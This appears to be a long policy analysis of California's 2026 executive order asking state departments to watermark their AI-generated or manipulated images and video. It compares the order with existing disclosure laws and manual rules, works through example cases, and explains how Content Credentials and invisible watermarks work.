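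A covered provider has to be a "person", and the Act doesn't define that word. California courts have read it to exclude public bodies in some laws and include them in others. The Supreme Court of California held in *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006) that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's False Claims Act. In *Kern County Water Agency v. Enforcers* (2010), the California Court of Appeal read "person" in a wildlife protection law to include state agencies, because the Legislature had expressly exempted public agencies from a prohibition in that law, which would have been pointless if the prohibition had never applied to them.

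The AI Transparency Act has no exemption for public agencies, so the reasoning in *Kern* doesn't apply. The penalties also suggest that the Legislature had private companies in mind, since it would be strange for the attorney general to sue another part of the state government for $5,000 a day. Neither point is conclusive, but together they make it more likely than not that a state department isn't a "person" under the Act.

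Even if it is, the department must have created, coded or otherwise produced the GenAI system. A department that adds a company's chatbot to its website probably hasn't done so, because the company made the system. A department that downloads an open-source image model, retrains it and offers it to the public comes much closer to producing one. Becker removed the threshold to cover people who modify open-source systems.

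The duty to add hidden marks applies only to images, video and audio, so any text answers from the pilot website will not need them. If the website also generates explanatory pictures or reads its answers aloud in a synthetic voice, the Act could apply to those.

The old Act also exempted websites that provided only certain kinds of content not generated by users, including "interactive experiences", which it did not define. A department might have argued that a public service website provided such experiences. SB 1000 ruled out that argument by narrowing the exemption to video games, as Morrison Foerster explained.

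If a department turned out to be a covered provider, SB 1000 would let it send users to a third party's verification tool instead of building its own. That tool would have to meet the Act's requirements, read the department's hidden marks and be easy to reach from the GenAI system. The department would still have to make sure that its system embedded the marks.

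## What labels did agencies already owe, and is the order the first of its kind?

California departments already had to disclose some uses of GenAI when Newsom signed the order. Since January 2025, a state law has required a disclaimer when a department uses GenAI to communicate with someone about government services. The State Administrative Manual added a broader disclosure rule in February 2025. A line of text beside a picture could satisfy either rule, whereas Item 5 of the order calls for a mark in the picture or its file.

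### The disclaimer law

The law began as SB 896, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2024. Its disclosure rule, the California Legislature's *Government Code section 11549.66*, applies when a state agency or department uses GenAI to "directly communicate with a person" about government services and benefits. The communication must include a disclaimer that GenAI generated it, and the placement depends on the medium:

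- in letters, emails and other occasional messages, prominently at the start
- in chatbots and other continuous online exchanges, prominently throughout
- in audio, spoken at the start and the end
- in video, prominently on screen throughout

The list has no entry for still images. If a department used GenAI to write and illustrate a letter about a benefit, a disclaimer at the top of the letter would probably be enough. If GenAI produced only the illustration, the law may not apply, because the disclaimer has to be about the communication, which an employee wrote.

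The department must also explain how to contact a human employee, or link to a web page that does. This requirement makes more sense for a chatbot, which might misunderstand someone's question about unemployment benefits, than for a picture.

State departments have no exception for messages that an employee has checked, though the Legislature wrote one for health care. The California Legislature's *Health and Safety Code § 1339.75*, which has the same rule for video, lets a clinic leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The contrast suggests that state departments can't avoid the disclaimer by having a caseworker read a GenAI letter before sending it.

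The law's biggest limit for pictures is that it covers only direct communication with a person, while departments publish most of their pictures for everyone. Assemblymember Tri Ta introduced AB 2412 to extend the disclaimer to general public announcements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *AB 2412* (2026), its analysis for a hearing eight days after Newsom signed the order, that existing law covered only direct communication about benefits and services. The Assembly Appropriations Committee agreed in its own analysis, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026). It gave social media posts, press releases and public health messages as examples of AI-made content that needed no disclosure under current law, and it expected the cost of closing the gap to be minor.

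The Assembly passed the bill by 73 votes to 0 in May. In June, Ta narrowed it to cases where a department uses GenAI "instead of a natural person" to communicate, and excluded its use as a drafting aid. The narrower bill would probably not have covered most illustrations, since an employee who adds an AI-made picture to a notice is still the one communicating. A Senate committee cancelled the bill's final hearing at Ta's request on 26 June, and CalMatters lists no later action. The two-year legislative session ended on 31 August, so the bill has almost certainly died.

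### The broader rule in the manual

A state rule already seemed to cover much of the gap, though the committees' analyses of AB 2412 don't mention it. Section 4986.10 of the California State Administrative Manual, one of the GenAI chapters that CDT announced in Technology Letter 25-01, requires a disclosure on "All content created or substantially altered by GenAI". Ta's office argued that agencies would disclose AI use inconsistently "in the absence of a standard rule", but the manual had contained such a rule for a year.

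The manual's sample disclaimer is one sentence in which the department names the medium, such as "image" or "video", and states that it "has been generated, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence". Departments can use other words. The manual sets no size, colour or position, but the disclaimer on content for government services must come before the person uses or consumes the content.

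The manual is broader than the statute. It covers content, so a picture can need a disclosure even when a person wrote the text around it. It includes material that GenAI substantially altered as well as material it created. It also requires a way for people to opt out of communicating with GenAI and speak to a real person, whereas the statute requires only contact information.

The rule's introduction, however, limits the disclosure duties to GenAI that "involves state data, or provides public service", and their stated purpose is to notify "consumers that they are interacting with GenAI". Someone looking at a picture isn't interacting with GenAI in the ordinary sense, so a department could argue that the rule is meant for chatbots and automated letters.

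Other parts of the manual give that argument some support. The disclosure rule is in a chapter called "Privacy for GenAI", and the only AI statute in the chapter's list of references is section 11549.66. In the letter announcing the chapter, the California Department of Technology's summary mentioned data privacy and security but not disclosure. A communications officer who read only the letter would not have learned that AI-made pictures might need a label.

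But the broad reading fits the rule's structure better. The duty to disclose "all content" comes first, and a separate paragraph adds requirements for content that a department provides to a person for government services. If the first paragraph covered only those communications, it would add almost nothing. The sample disclaimer also lists images before any other medium. On this reading, a department that puts an AI-made picture of a flooded road on a storm closure notice already has to disclose it, because warning drivers is a public service. It is less clear whether the rule covers a picture in an internal staff newsletter.

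The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation chose the narrow reading for its operations manual. Its policy repeats the Administrative Manual's phrase about content that GenAI created or substantially altered but, like the statute, covers only direct communication about services and benefits. An AI-generated image in a prison recruitment post would arguably need no label under the department's policy, though it might need one under the Administrative Manual. The policy shows that people who had to apply the statewide rule did not find the broad reading obvious, although the department can't exempt itself from that rule by writing a narrower one.

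This is the text of section 4986.10 as it stood on 21 February 2025, the day after it took effect. The amendments of November 2025 and February 2026 changed other chapters, so the disclosure rule is probably unchanged, though CDT could have revised it since, for example to carry out item 5.

### The ban on deepfakes and impersonation

State departments may not use some AI-generated pictures, even with a label. The February 2025 version of Section 4986.12 of the California State Administrative Manual bars the governor's departments from using GenAI for spoofs or fraud, "including deepfake, impersonation, misinformation, phishing, or social engineering to harm individuals". It also bars content that "lacks broad factual verification or consensus".

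It isn't clear whether the words "to harm individuals" apply to the whole list or only to social engineering. If they apply only to social engineering, the manual bans every deepfake, even a video, made with a department director's consent, in which the director appears to speak Vietnamese. Applying them to the whole list would allow that video. This reading is more sensible, because the ban falls under the heading of spoofs and fraud, and a translated message made with the speaker's agreement is neither.

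The ban on misinformation matters more for everyday work. If a department generates an image of a particular highway under water and posts it as though it showed the current flooding, drivers could be misled about that highway even if the image has a watermark. The manual separately requires staff to verify GenAI output before using it and to review it for misinformation, so an employee can comply with a watermarking rule and still break these rules.

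Staff also must not "label content created from GenAI as their own", a rule the prison department copied into its policy. In effect, the rule bans false credit, so a department shouldn't credit an employee as the photographer of an AI-made picture. But it doesn't require the employee to add anything to the picture.

### The earlier study of provenance standards

In 2022, four years before the order, the California Legislature asked GovOps in *SB 1216* to look into the technology behind item 5. Adobe sponsored the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1216*, an analysis of an early version. In California, a bill's sponsor is the party that proposed it to its author. Adobe had an interest in the subject as a founder of C2PA, the industry group behind Content Credentials. The early version would have set up a Deepfake Working Group with members from several fields, but the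 final law gave the work to the secretary of GovOps.

California's *Government Code section 11547.5* required the secretary to develop a coordinated plan. This included investigating how feasible it was to develop standards and technologies for state departments to determine the provenance of digital content, and what the obstacles were. It also included finding ways for content creators to certify cryptographically that their content is authentic, and for the public to check this without giving up much privacy. The secretary also had to evaluate how deepfakes affected state government, businesses, residents and voters. The report was due by 1 October 2024.

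The evaluation depended on funding from the Legislature. SB 1216 provided none, though a later budget could have. A March 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *AB 2885* would have moved the deadline to 31 January 2025, which suggests that some lawmakers expected the report to be late. AGORA's *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024) shows that the enacted version, which Newsom signed three days before the report was due, kept the old date. The bill added a definition of AI to the section but changed little else in it. The section expired on 1 January 2025.

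Several searches found neither a plan nor a report. GovOps may have sent one to the Legislature without publicizing it, but if so, it had little visible influence, since neither the order nor the Governor's Office announcement mentions it.

Item 5's timetable looks ambitious given this history. The Legislature gave GovOps about 21 months to study whether provenance standards were feasible, while Newsom gave CDT and GovOps 120 days to tell every department how to apply watermarks. The task had become easier by 2026 because more companies were building marks into their image generators. But CDT apparently had no state study to start from, and questions remained, such as how to protect the privacy of people who make or appear in official pictures.

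### What item 5 adds

Item 5 differs from both disclosure rules in what it asks departments to do and in how firmly it asks.

| | Government Code section 11549.66 | Manual section 4986.10 | Item 5 of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2025 | 20 February 2025 | Guidance due by 28 July 2026 |
| Force | Legal duty | Mandatory state policy | Best practice guidance |
| Content | Direct communication about services and benefits | Content that GenAI created or substantially altered, if the GenAI involves state data or provides a public service | AI-generated or significantly manipulated images and video |
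| Text and audio | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Still images | Not named | Named in the sample disclaimer | Covered |
| What people receive | Disclaimer | Disclosure | Watermark |
| Placement | Set for each medium | Before use, for service content | Left to CDT |
| Human contact | Contact information | Contact information and a way to opt out | None |

A watermark is more likely than a disclaimer to stay with a picture after it leaves the department's website. Suppose the caption under the flooded road says that AI generated the image. If a local news site copies the picture without the caption, its readers have no way to know. A label printed on the image or a good invisible watermark would probably have been copied too. The caption still complies with the manual, which covers what the department publishes but not later copies.

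A hidden watermark can't replace the caption, because the manual's disclosure rule is meant to notify people, and most people will never run an official picture through a detector. A department that embeds an invisible watermark but publishes the picture without a caption or visible label would follow one possible version of CDT's guidance but probably violate section 4986.10. This matters more now that SB 1000 has removed the visible-label option, because the manual still appears to require departments to provide a readable disclosure.

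Since 1 January 2026, SB 524 has required an AI disclosure on each page of an official police report that an officer wrote with GenAI, according to Pillsbury's *California AI Law Table*. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* adds that the officer must sign to confirm the report's accuracy, and that the agency must keep the first AI-generated draft so that others can tell which parts a person wrote. Although the law covers text, it comes closer to provenance than a simple disclaimer does because it preserves a history of changes. The agency keeps that history in its own files, whereas Content Credentials would attach it to the image.

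### Was it the first such measure in the country?

The California Governor's Office described the planned watermarking recommendations as "the first of its kind nationwide". The sentence leaves "kind" undefined, and the claim is much easier to defend on a narrow reading than a broad one.

The closest precedent is a federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.5 required the Commerce Department to report on methods for labelling synthetic content and authenticating real content, and then to develop guidance on them. The White House budget office then had to issue guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating the official digital content they "produce or publish". NIST's report on synthetic content came out of this work. Section 10.1 also called for recommendations to agencies on reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label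 their GenAI tools' output.

This is very close to item 5, since both orders have a technology or budget office write guidance for agencies on marking the agencies' own media. Biden's was broader in one respect, because authentication would have covered genuine photographs as well as AI-made ones. Newsom therefore wasn't the first American executive to order such guidance. But the budget office had not issued its guidance on official content when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. If CDT has completed its guidance, it could be the first American body to do so.

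Congress had also directed the Defense Department to run a pilot programme on open industry standards for provenance, in the defence authorization law for fiscal year 2024, which Biden signed in December 2023. The pilot concerned official photographs and videos that the department distributes to the public. A provenance record helps a journalist confirm that a real military photograph came from the department and see whether anyone has changed it since. That is almost the reverse of item 5's purpose, which is to warn viewers that AI, not a camera, produced the picture. The same technical standard can do both, so the pilot weakens any claim that California was the first government in the country to consider marking official media, though it doesn't disprove a claim limited to AI-generated pictures.

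Other states also had rules on labels. Washington's technology agency issued interim guidelines in August 2023 under which staff should clearly label AI-generated content in official use and describe how they reviewed it. Kentucky went further in 2025 with a statute, Senate Bill 4, which requires state bodies to give a clear and conspicuous disclaimer when they use GenAI to produce information that residents or businesses can access. Both measures cover more types of content than item 5. Texas requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, but that rule, much like California's disclaimer law, is about chatbots and similar tools.

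Neither Washington's guidelines nor Kentucky's law requires a mark inside an image file, so they are closer to California's section 4986.10 than to item 5. Newsom may well still have been the first governor to order statewide guidance specifically on watermarking the state's own AI-made images and video. State technology offices publish many policies with little publicity, though, and one of them could have recommended watermarks earlier. The governor's claim is wrong if it means that nobody in the country had previously told government agencies to label AI-made content, because California's own manual already did.

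The claim was only about the United States, so European law doesn't contradict it, but the European Union has gone further than California. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. It separately requires those who use a system to disclose a "deep fake", which the Act defines as an AI-made or manipulated image, video or recording that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. These users, whom the Act calls "deployers", expressly include public authorities. The Act, adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, the day California's AI Transparency Act took effect. The European Commission later proposed extra time for companies whose systems were already on the market.

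A European roads agency that publishes a realistic AI-made picture of flooding on a known highway would therefore legally have to tell viewers that AI made it, even if the company that made the generator had already added a hidden mark. It would not have to disclose this for an obvious cartoon of a flooded road, since nobody would take it for a photograph. The agency also need not disclose the use of AI in text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, an exception that California's disclaimer law lacks. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined for breaking these rules.

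## Which images and videos have to be marked?

Item 5 of the order covers "AI-generated or significantly manipulated images or video". Any AI-generated image or video counts, however harmless, because "significantly" applies only to manipulation. Unless CDT defines "significantly manipulated" in its guidance, departments have to decide how much manipulation is significant and whether manipulation done without AI counts.

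### Does the manipulation have to involve AI?

On 4 September 2025, Newsom's press office posted a photograph of President Trump on X with no comment. The Associated Press had taken the original at a golf tournament in 2022. Schenk (2025), in *Edited Photo Of Trump With Bloated Face*, compared the two and found that someone had digitally enlarged the chin and neck, but did not identify the software. Whether such a picture needs a mark depends on the software if item 5 covers only manipulation by AI, but not if it covers manipulation by any means.

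The grammar favours the broader reading. A hyphen joins "AI" to "generated", while "significantly manipulated" is a separate phrase with its own adverb. The Governor's Office could have written "AI-generated or AI-manipulated". State law already offered models for both readings. In the expired section 11547.5 of the Government Code, the Legislature defined a deepfake as content "generated or manipulated by artificial intelligence", but defined a "digital content forgery" as content fabricated or manipulated with any technology to mislead. The broader reading also makes sense if the purpose is to limit misinformation, since a faked picture is equally misleading whichever program made it.

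The context favours the narrower reading. The order is about AI throughout, and a recital lists "manipulation of information" as a risk of GenAI without mentioning photo editing in general. The two code sections that CDT has to follow also deal only with GenAI systems, and there would be no such system to name in a hidden mark on a picture that someone retouched by hand.

The narrower reading is probably what Newsom meant, since it would be strange to bring decades-old kinds of photo editing under a new state policy with two words in an AI order. But CDT can still recommend marks for misleading edits of any kind. One practical reason to do so is that an employee may not know whether a particular button uses AI, but can see what it did to the picture. Techdirt, criticising a 2024 California law on AI in political advertisements, pointed out that editing tools will increasingly use AI in the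 background to fix lighting or adjust clouds.

### Four thresholds

California has used at least four tests for how much change matters.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it looks at | Must AI be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Significantly manipulated" | Item 5 of the order | Amount or importance of the change, undefined | Unclear |
| "Substantially altered" | State Administrative Manual, section 4986.10 | Amount or importance of the change, undefined | Yes |
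| "Minor modification" | AI Transparency Act, since SB 1000 | Kind of edit: eight are minor, all others count | Yes |
| "Deepfake" | Government Code section 11547.5, now expired | Effect on the viewer, plus whether the people shown consented | Yes |

The amount of change is a poor guide by itself to whether an edited image needs marking. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a real photograph from Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. The White House account then posted an altered version in which she was crying, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The edit changed a small part of the picture but made her reaction look very different. Brightening the same photograph would have changed nearly every pixel without misleading anyone.

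"Significantly" and "substantially" therefore work better as measures of importance. CDT could borrow a definition from the California State Administrative Manual, which was written for contracts and describes a "material impact" as a "significant, substantial effect" that would "reasonably influence a decision-making process". If CDT adapted that definition to images and videos, a change would be significant when it could reasonably affect what a viewer believes or decides.

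SB 1000's list is easier for employees to apply because it requires no judgement about viewers. But it can misclassify both misleading and harmless edits. Cropping always counts as minor, even if it removes the fire engines that show a blaze is a training exercise, while using AI to erase a litter bin never does. The advocacy group CITED also objected that the listed edits would go unrecorded in a picture's provenance information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

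The deepfake definition comes closest to describing deception, since the content must "falsely appear to be authentic or truthful". But it is too narrow for images from state agencies, because the content must also show people appearing to say or do things they didn't. A fake photograph of a collapsed bridge with nobody on it would not count as a deepfake.

A sensible rule for CDT would combine two of these tests. Staff could treat the eight minor edits as acceptable unless one changes what the picture appears to show. For any other edit, they would ask whether it could affect what a viewer believes or decides.

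### The costs of marking too much or too little

If departments put a visible warning on every retouched photograph, people will learn to ignore it, and they may also start to doubt real pictures. In June 2025, Newsom posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Critics claimed that one was AI-generated or came from the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Dirks, writing for the fact-checking service NewsGuard, found both claims baseless. *NO EVIDENCE Newsom Used AI Image Of National Guard Troops* (Miller, 2025) reported that the photographs had appeared in the San Francisco Chronicle, and that one accuser's only evidence was red arrows pointing at unremarkable details. Such accusations would have been easier to make if the state had labelled the photographs "manipulated" because someone had brightened them.

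If AI-made pictures are left unmarked, people who want to check a picture may have no reliable way to do so. In December 2026, fake photographs of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread on several platforms. Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through ZeroGPT, a popular detector that estimates from a picture's appearance whether it is AI-made, and it rated one "93% real". Another detector also rated the picture real, with high confidence. The photographs contained an invisible watermark showing that someone had made them with OpenAI's tools. Without the watermark, someone who checked the pictures with those two detectors would have been more convinced that they were genuine.

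Because of these drawbacks, departments should treat hidden and visible marks differently. A hidden mark on a harmless picture bothers nobody, so departments should keep hidden marks on everything that GenAI makes or alters. On edited photographs, they should use visible labels only for changes that matter to viewers. They have less choice with wholly AI-made pictures, since the manual already appears to require a readable disclosure on those. Hidden marks may also become more noticeable after January 2027, when large platforms have to start reading provenance data. A real photograph with a trivial AI edit could then appear on social media with a notice that the department never intended.

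### Edited photographs

A department that crops a wildfire photograph and corrects its colours doesn't need to mark it, because both edits are on SB 1000's list and neither normally changes what the picture shows. It would need to mark the photograph if heavy colour correction turned grey smoke orange and made the fire look much closer to a town. In that case, the department should use the original instead, because a label would be a poor remedy for a misleading picture of an emergency.

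Suppose the same photograph is blurry, and an employee sharpens it with an AI tool that adds details it predicts should be there, such as windows, branches or flames. Sharpening and scaling are both on the list, so the company behind the tool could argue that the modification was minor. But ordinary sharpening only strengthens edges that the camera recorded. The Senate's analysis shows that in April 2026 the bill also listed "resampling" (recalculating a picture's pixels). The Legislature later dropped that word, which slightly weakens the company's argument. The department should mark the photograph as altered by AI, and shouldn't use it at all where residents might be looking for their own homes.

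Generative fill replaces part of a picture with AI-made pixels that match the surroundings. An employee might use it to remove a bystander from a photograph of a new playground. This edit isn't on the list in the CalMatters text of SB 1000, so the tool should add a hidden mark, which the department should keep. The photograph doesn't need a visible label, since nobody would judge the playground differently with the bystander there. But removing a protester from a photograph of a public hearing is significant, however few pixels it affects, because it changes the record of the event. The deepfake definition probably wouldn't cover this edit, because it concerns what people appear to say or do, and the protester no longer appears.

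### Cartoons, presenters and dubbed speeches

Item 5 has no exception for pictures that are obviously unreal, so an AI-made cartoon of a family on a benefits page needs a mark. A hidden mark and a short caption would be enough, and the caption would also satisfy the manual's disclosure rule.

RightsTech's *CA's Newsom Issues AI Executive Order After Trump Push* raised the related question of how watermarking would affect works that are only partly made with GenAI. A common example is a leaflet that explains eligibility rules and includes one AI-made cartoon. The department should mark only the cartoon, because a label on the whole leaflet would wrongly suggest that AI had also written the rules.

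A video with an AI presenter needs a visible notice that stays on screen, even though an invented presenter might fall outside the deepfake definition because no real person appears to say anything. Viewers could reasonably take the presenter for a state employee, and they may give more weight to advice they think a person is willing to vouch for.

Dubbing a real official's speech into Spanish is harder to classify. If AI also changes the official's lip movements to match, the manipulation is significant even though the altered area is small, because the official appears to speak words they never spoke. The official's consent would take the video outside the deepfake definition, but viewers still wouldn't know that AI had altered it, so the department should mark it. A specific label such as "Translated and dubbed with AI" is best, because "AI-generated" alone could lead people to think the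 official never gave the speech.

If the department replaces only the soundtrack, without changing the lip movements, item 5 arguably doesn't apply because nobody has manipulated the images, though viewers would still benefit from the same label.

### Fraud warnings and maps

A consumer protection agency might want to show residents a real deepfake, such as a scam video in which a fake state official asks for bank details. Item 5's wording covers the clip because it is not limited to pictures that a department made itself. The manual's ban on deepfakes probably doesn't prevent the agency from showing it. The California Department of General Services' *ACCEPTABLE USE OF GenAI* (2026) applies the ban to what staff use GenAI to do or create, and a criminal made this video.

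An agency that republishes a scam video should put a large label such as "FAKE" across the whole picture. Someone could crop out a caption or a small corner label and circulate the scam again with the apparent backing of a state website. The agency should also keep an untouched copy as evidence. If it adds a provenance record to the published version, the record should show that the agency added the label and did not make the video.

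A map drawn by AI-written code probably doesn't need a mark. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to write a program that plots road closures, then runs it on the state's own data. AI wrote the program, but the program is ordinary software that draws the map from real data. If a road is in the wrong place, the data or the code is wrong, and a watermark wouldn't help anyone find the error. The analyst should check the code and name the data source. If the analyst instead asks an image generator to draw the map, the department should mark it because the generator can make up roads, though it would be better not to use that map for closures at all.

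### Satire from the governor's press office

Newsom's press office has been one of the state's most visible users of AI-made pictures. In August 2025 it posted a fake Time magazine cover of Newsom wearing a crown, which drew 5.6 million views on X, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Newsom has touted AI's lofty potential* (2025). Other AI-made pictures from the office showed Trump dressed as a communist dictator and the musician Kid Rock, a Trump supporter, urging people to support Newsom. TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Joins Trump AI Meme War* describes a video the office posted later in 2025, in which a "deepfake version" of Vice President JD Vance presented a history of couches. The office also mocked Trump with AI-created images and memes, some with his head edited onto a pig's body, according to TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Roasts 'Piggy' Trump in Flurry of AI-Generated Memes*.

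The Chronicle did not mention labels on any of the pictures it described. It reported that Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies deepfakes, thought the office should probably label them even when the use of AI is obvious, which suggests that the office hadn't. Farid called this a quibble and was more worried about whether politicians should be "opening up those gates to deepfakes in politics" at all.

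Other critics accused Newsom of a double standard. RedState (2025), a conservative site, wrote that he had signed laws against election deepfakes and then used the same technology on his opponents. The Chronicle noted that the dictator picture resembled one of the AI-made images of Kamala Harris that Newsom said had prompted him to sign one of those laws. When criticized for the posts, Newsom said of Trump, "I'm following his example." His office told KQED that he was "holding a mirror to MAGA".

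The charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the 2024 laws than for the order. Those laws covered deceptive election content, and Lead Stories' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Did NOT Sign Bill Banning Memes And Parody* (2024) notes that at least one exempted satire and parody. Item 5 covers the state's own pictures and has no such exemption. If Newsom expects a department to mark a harmless cartoon on a benefits page, it is hard to see why his press office shouldn't mark a fake endorsement from a real musician.

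The pictures clearly fall within "AI-generated or significantly manipulated images or video", but the office that posted them may not be covered. Item 5 is addressed to "departments and agencies", while item 3 of the same order uses the broader phrase "state entities". The governor's office isn't a department or agency in the usual sense, and it fits poorly into the manual's two categories of state body. The narrower category covers bodies "under the direct authority of the Governor", which hardly describes the governor's own office. The governor is a constitutional officer, but the wider category appears to add only bodies outside the control of the executive branch.

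Item 5 would not cover campaign material, and Newsom uses campaign accounts for some messages. But much of the sparring comes from his official communications staff of 24, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Inside Gavin Newsom’s Taxpayer-Funded Team That Never Stops Posting* (2026). Taxpayers pay the staff at least $2.6 million a year, and four of them produce social media content for official accounts. The report appeared in October 2026, more than six months after Newsom signed the order.

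Free speech is not much of an obstacle either. In *Kohls v Bonta*, a court struck down a California election deepfake law after private satirists sued. But Newsom would not be restricting anyone else's speech by telling his own staff to label the state's posts.

Some of the office's jokes need a label much more than others. Few people will believe that Vance hosts a programme about couches. The puffed-up photograph of Trump was more likely to mislead because it was realistic and had no caption, and fact-checkers had to explain that it wasn't genuine. The Kid Rock endorsement could also mislead people once someone copies it without the account's name. A small "AI-generated" label would make these posts only slightly less funny, and a hidden watermark wouldn't affect the humour at all.

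Reposts are harder to deal with. The Daily Beast reported that in 2026 Trump posted a picture of Newsom as a zombie, and the press office reposted it with a joke about Trump's health. The office didn't make the picture, and readers could hardly have mistaken it for a photograph. If the office wanted to identify it as AI-made, a few words in the caption would be enough.

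## How does a department mark a file and keep the mark in place?

A department can pick a generator that adds hidden marks automatically, so it does not need its own marking technology. It can then keep those marks intact until the file reaches the public and add a label that people can see. Keeping the marks intact is the hardest part, because editing programs, websites and social media platforms routinely replace the original file with a new one, which can lose the marks.

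Suppose a state fire agency uses GenAI to make the pictures and narration for a 30-second video that shows homeowners how to clear dry brush from around a house. In its 2024 toolkit for departments, the State of California listed "public awareness campaign materials", including videos, among the common uses of GenAI. The agency plans to post the video on its website and then on a social media account.

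### Which tools can staff use?

Under the California State Administrative Manual, staff of the governor's departments may use only accounts and equipment that the state has approved or provided, so an employee can't use an unapproved personal account to make the video.

The tools that the California Department of Technology (CDT) has offered statewide are general assistants, and it has not promoted them for making pictures. Poppy, which CDT built, became available to all departments on 1 July 2026, according to CDT's announcement, *Poppy* (2026). CDT's *Poppy* page on the state's GenAI website advertises ten models, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Nova. Some of the companies behind them also make image generators, but the uses listed in CDT's *Meet Poppy* all involve text, data or code. Since September, departments have been able to request their own version of Poppy and choose its models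 and features, according to CDT's *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available* (2026). A department could perhaps use that option to add an image generator.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) also negotiated a half-price deal for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The uses it named in *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) were again mostly document work, analysis and routine administration.

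ChatGPT is a more obvious way for agencies to make AI images. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*, published on 4 December 2026, announced a statewide agreement for ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reported that agencies pay no monthly fee per user and half the usual price for usage. According to OpenAI's help page, images from ChatGPT contain both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio in July but has not announced it for video.

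Departments can also buy tools through cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, or through a licensing programme that includes some GenAI products from Adobe, Google and Microsoft, according to the California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025). Individual state bodies also approve tools for their own staff. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's campaign finance rules, has approved Microsoft Copilot and requires a specific disclosure on public-facing work, according to GovTech.

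A Google generator would be a sensible choice for the wildfire video. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says people can check all three kinds of media from its models for SynthID. The agency should still test a sample file before committing to any tool, because marks can vary between products from the same company. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, warns that some OpenAI output contains no supported signal, depending on the product, model, file format and date.

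### What goes into a Content Credentials record?

The agency's generator may add a Content Credentials record as well as a SynthID watermark. The standard for these records is C2PA's *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, 5 January 2026).

The generator first writes a series of statements about the video, which the previous version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls assertions. One might state that a particular model created the video at 10.15 that morning. Others can describe edits, the device that recorded a picture, or how the record is tied to the file.

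The most important field for item 5 is the "digital source type", which records how the content was made. Its value for wholly AI-made media is "trained algorithmic media", and there are separate values for composites with AI-made parts and for digital camera pictures. Without this field, viewers would learn little about AI from a Content Credentials record, since cameras and ordinary editing programs write such records too. OpenAI's checking tool likewise reports its credentials as detected only if the record includes an AI-generation action.

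The generator then ties the record to the video with a hash. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 version. If someone changes a single pixel of the video, the function gives a completely different number. If someone copies the record onto a different video, the new video's hash won't match the one in the record, which reveals the copying. The calculation has to skip the part of the file where the record is stored, because the record contains the hash.

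Next, the generator creates a document called the claim, which lists the assertions and a hash of each one. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have. Software can check the signature with a matching public key. A certificate connects that public key to a named organisation, and a certificate authority vouches for the connection. C2PA (2025) built the system from existing standards, and its certificates use X.509, the format browsers rely on to identify secure websites.

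According to C2PA's document on its trust model, the signature shows who signed the claim and that nobody has since changed the claim, the assertions or the video. It does not show that the assertions are true. A dishonest signer could declare that a camera recorded the burning hillside, so a checker has to decide which signers to believe. OpenAI's tool distinguishes between records that are "trusted", "valid", "invalid" and "not present". In the C2PA standard, a valid record is intact and correctly signed, and a trusted one also has a certificate from an authority on the checker's list.

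### How does an invisible watermark hold a message?

An invisible watermark carries its message in the picture itself. A simple scheme for storing one bit, a 1 or a 0, shows how.

The generator and the detector share a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The generator adds the pattern to the picture's brightness values to write a 1 and subtracts it to write a 0. This makes each pixel one step brighter or darker on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see.

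To read the bit, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pattern's value at that pixel, and averages these products over the whole picture. The picture is unrelated to the random pattern, so its contributions mostly cancel out. The watermark's contributions all have the same sign and average to +1 or −1. In a picture of a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the noise left by the picture is about 50 ÷ √1,000,000, or 0.05. The signal is twenty times as large, so the detector can read the bit easily.

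A longer message needs more patterns, which must all share the same small change in brightness. With 32 patterns at a strength of 0.2 each, a typical pixel still changes by about one step, but the signal for each bit is only four times the noise. Adding more bits would make the message unreliable or the watermark visible, so a watermark usually carries only a short identifier or the fact that it is present.

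A video gives the detector more data than a single image does. A 30-second video at 24 frames per second has 720 frames, and the generator can repeat the message in all of them. If an editor cuts ten seconds, the remaining frames still contain the message.

The simple scheme would fail if someone cropped or resized the picture, because the pixels would no longer line up with the pattern. To avoid this, newer systems use neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. When Google DeepMind introduced SynthID in 2023, it described two models trained together, one that adds the watermark and one that finds it. Developers can train such models on cropped and compressed copies of watermarked images so that the second model learns to find the watermark in them.

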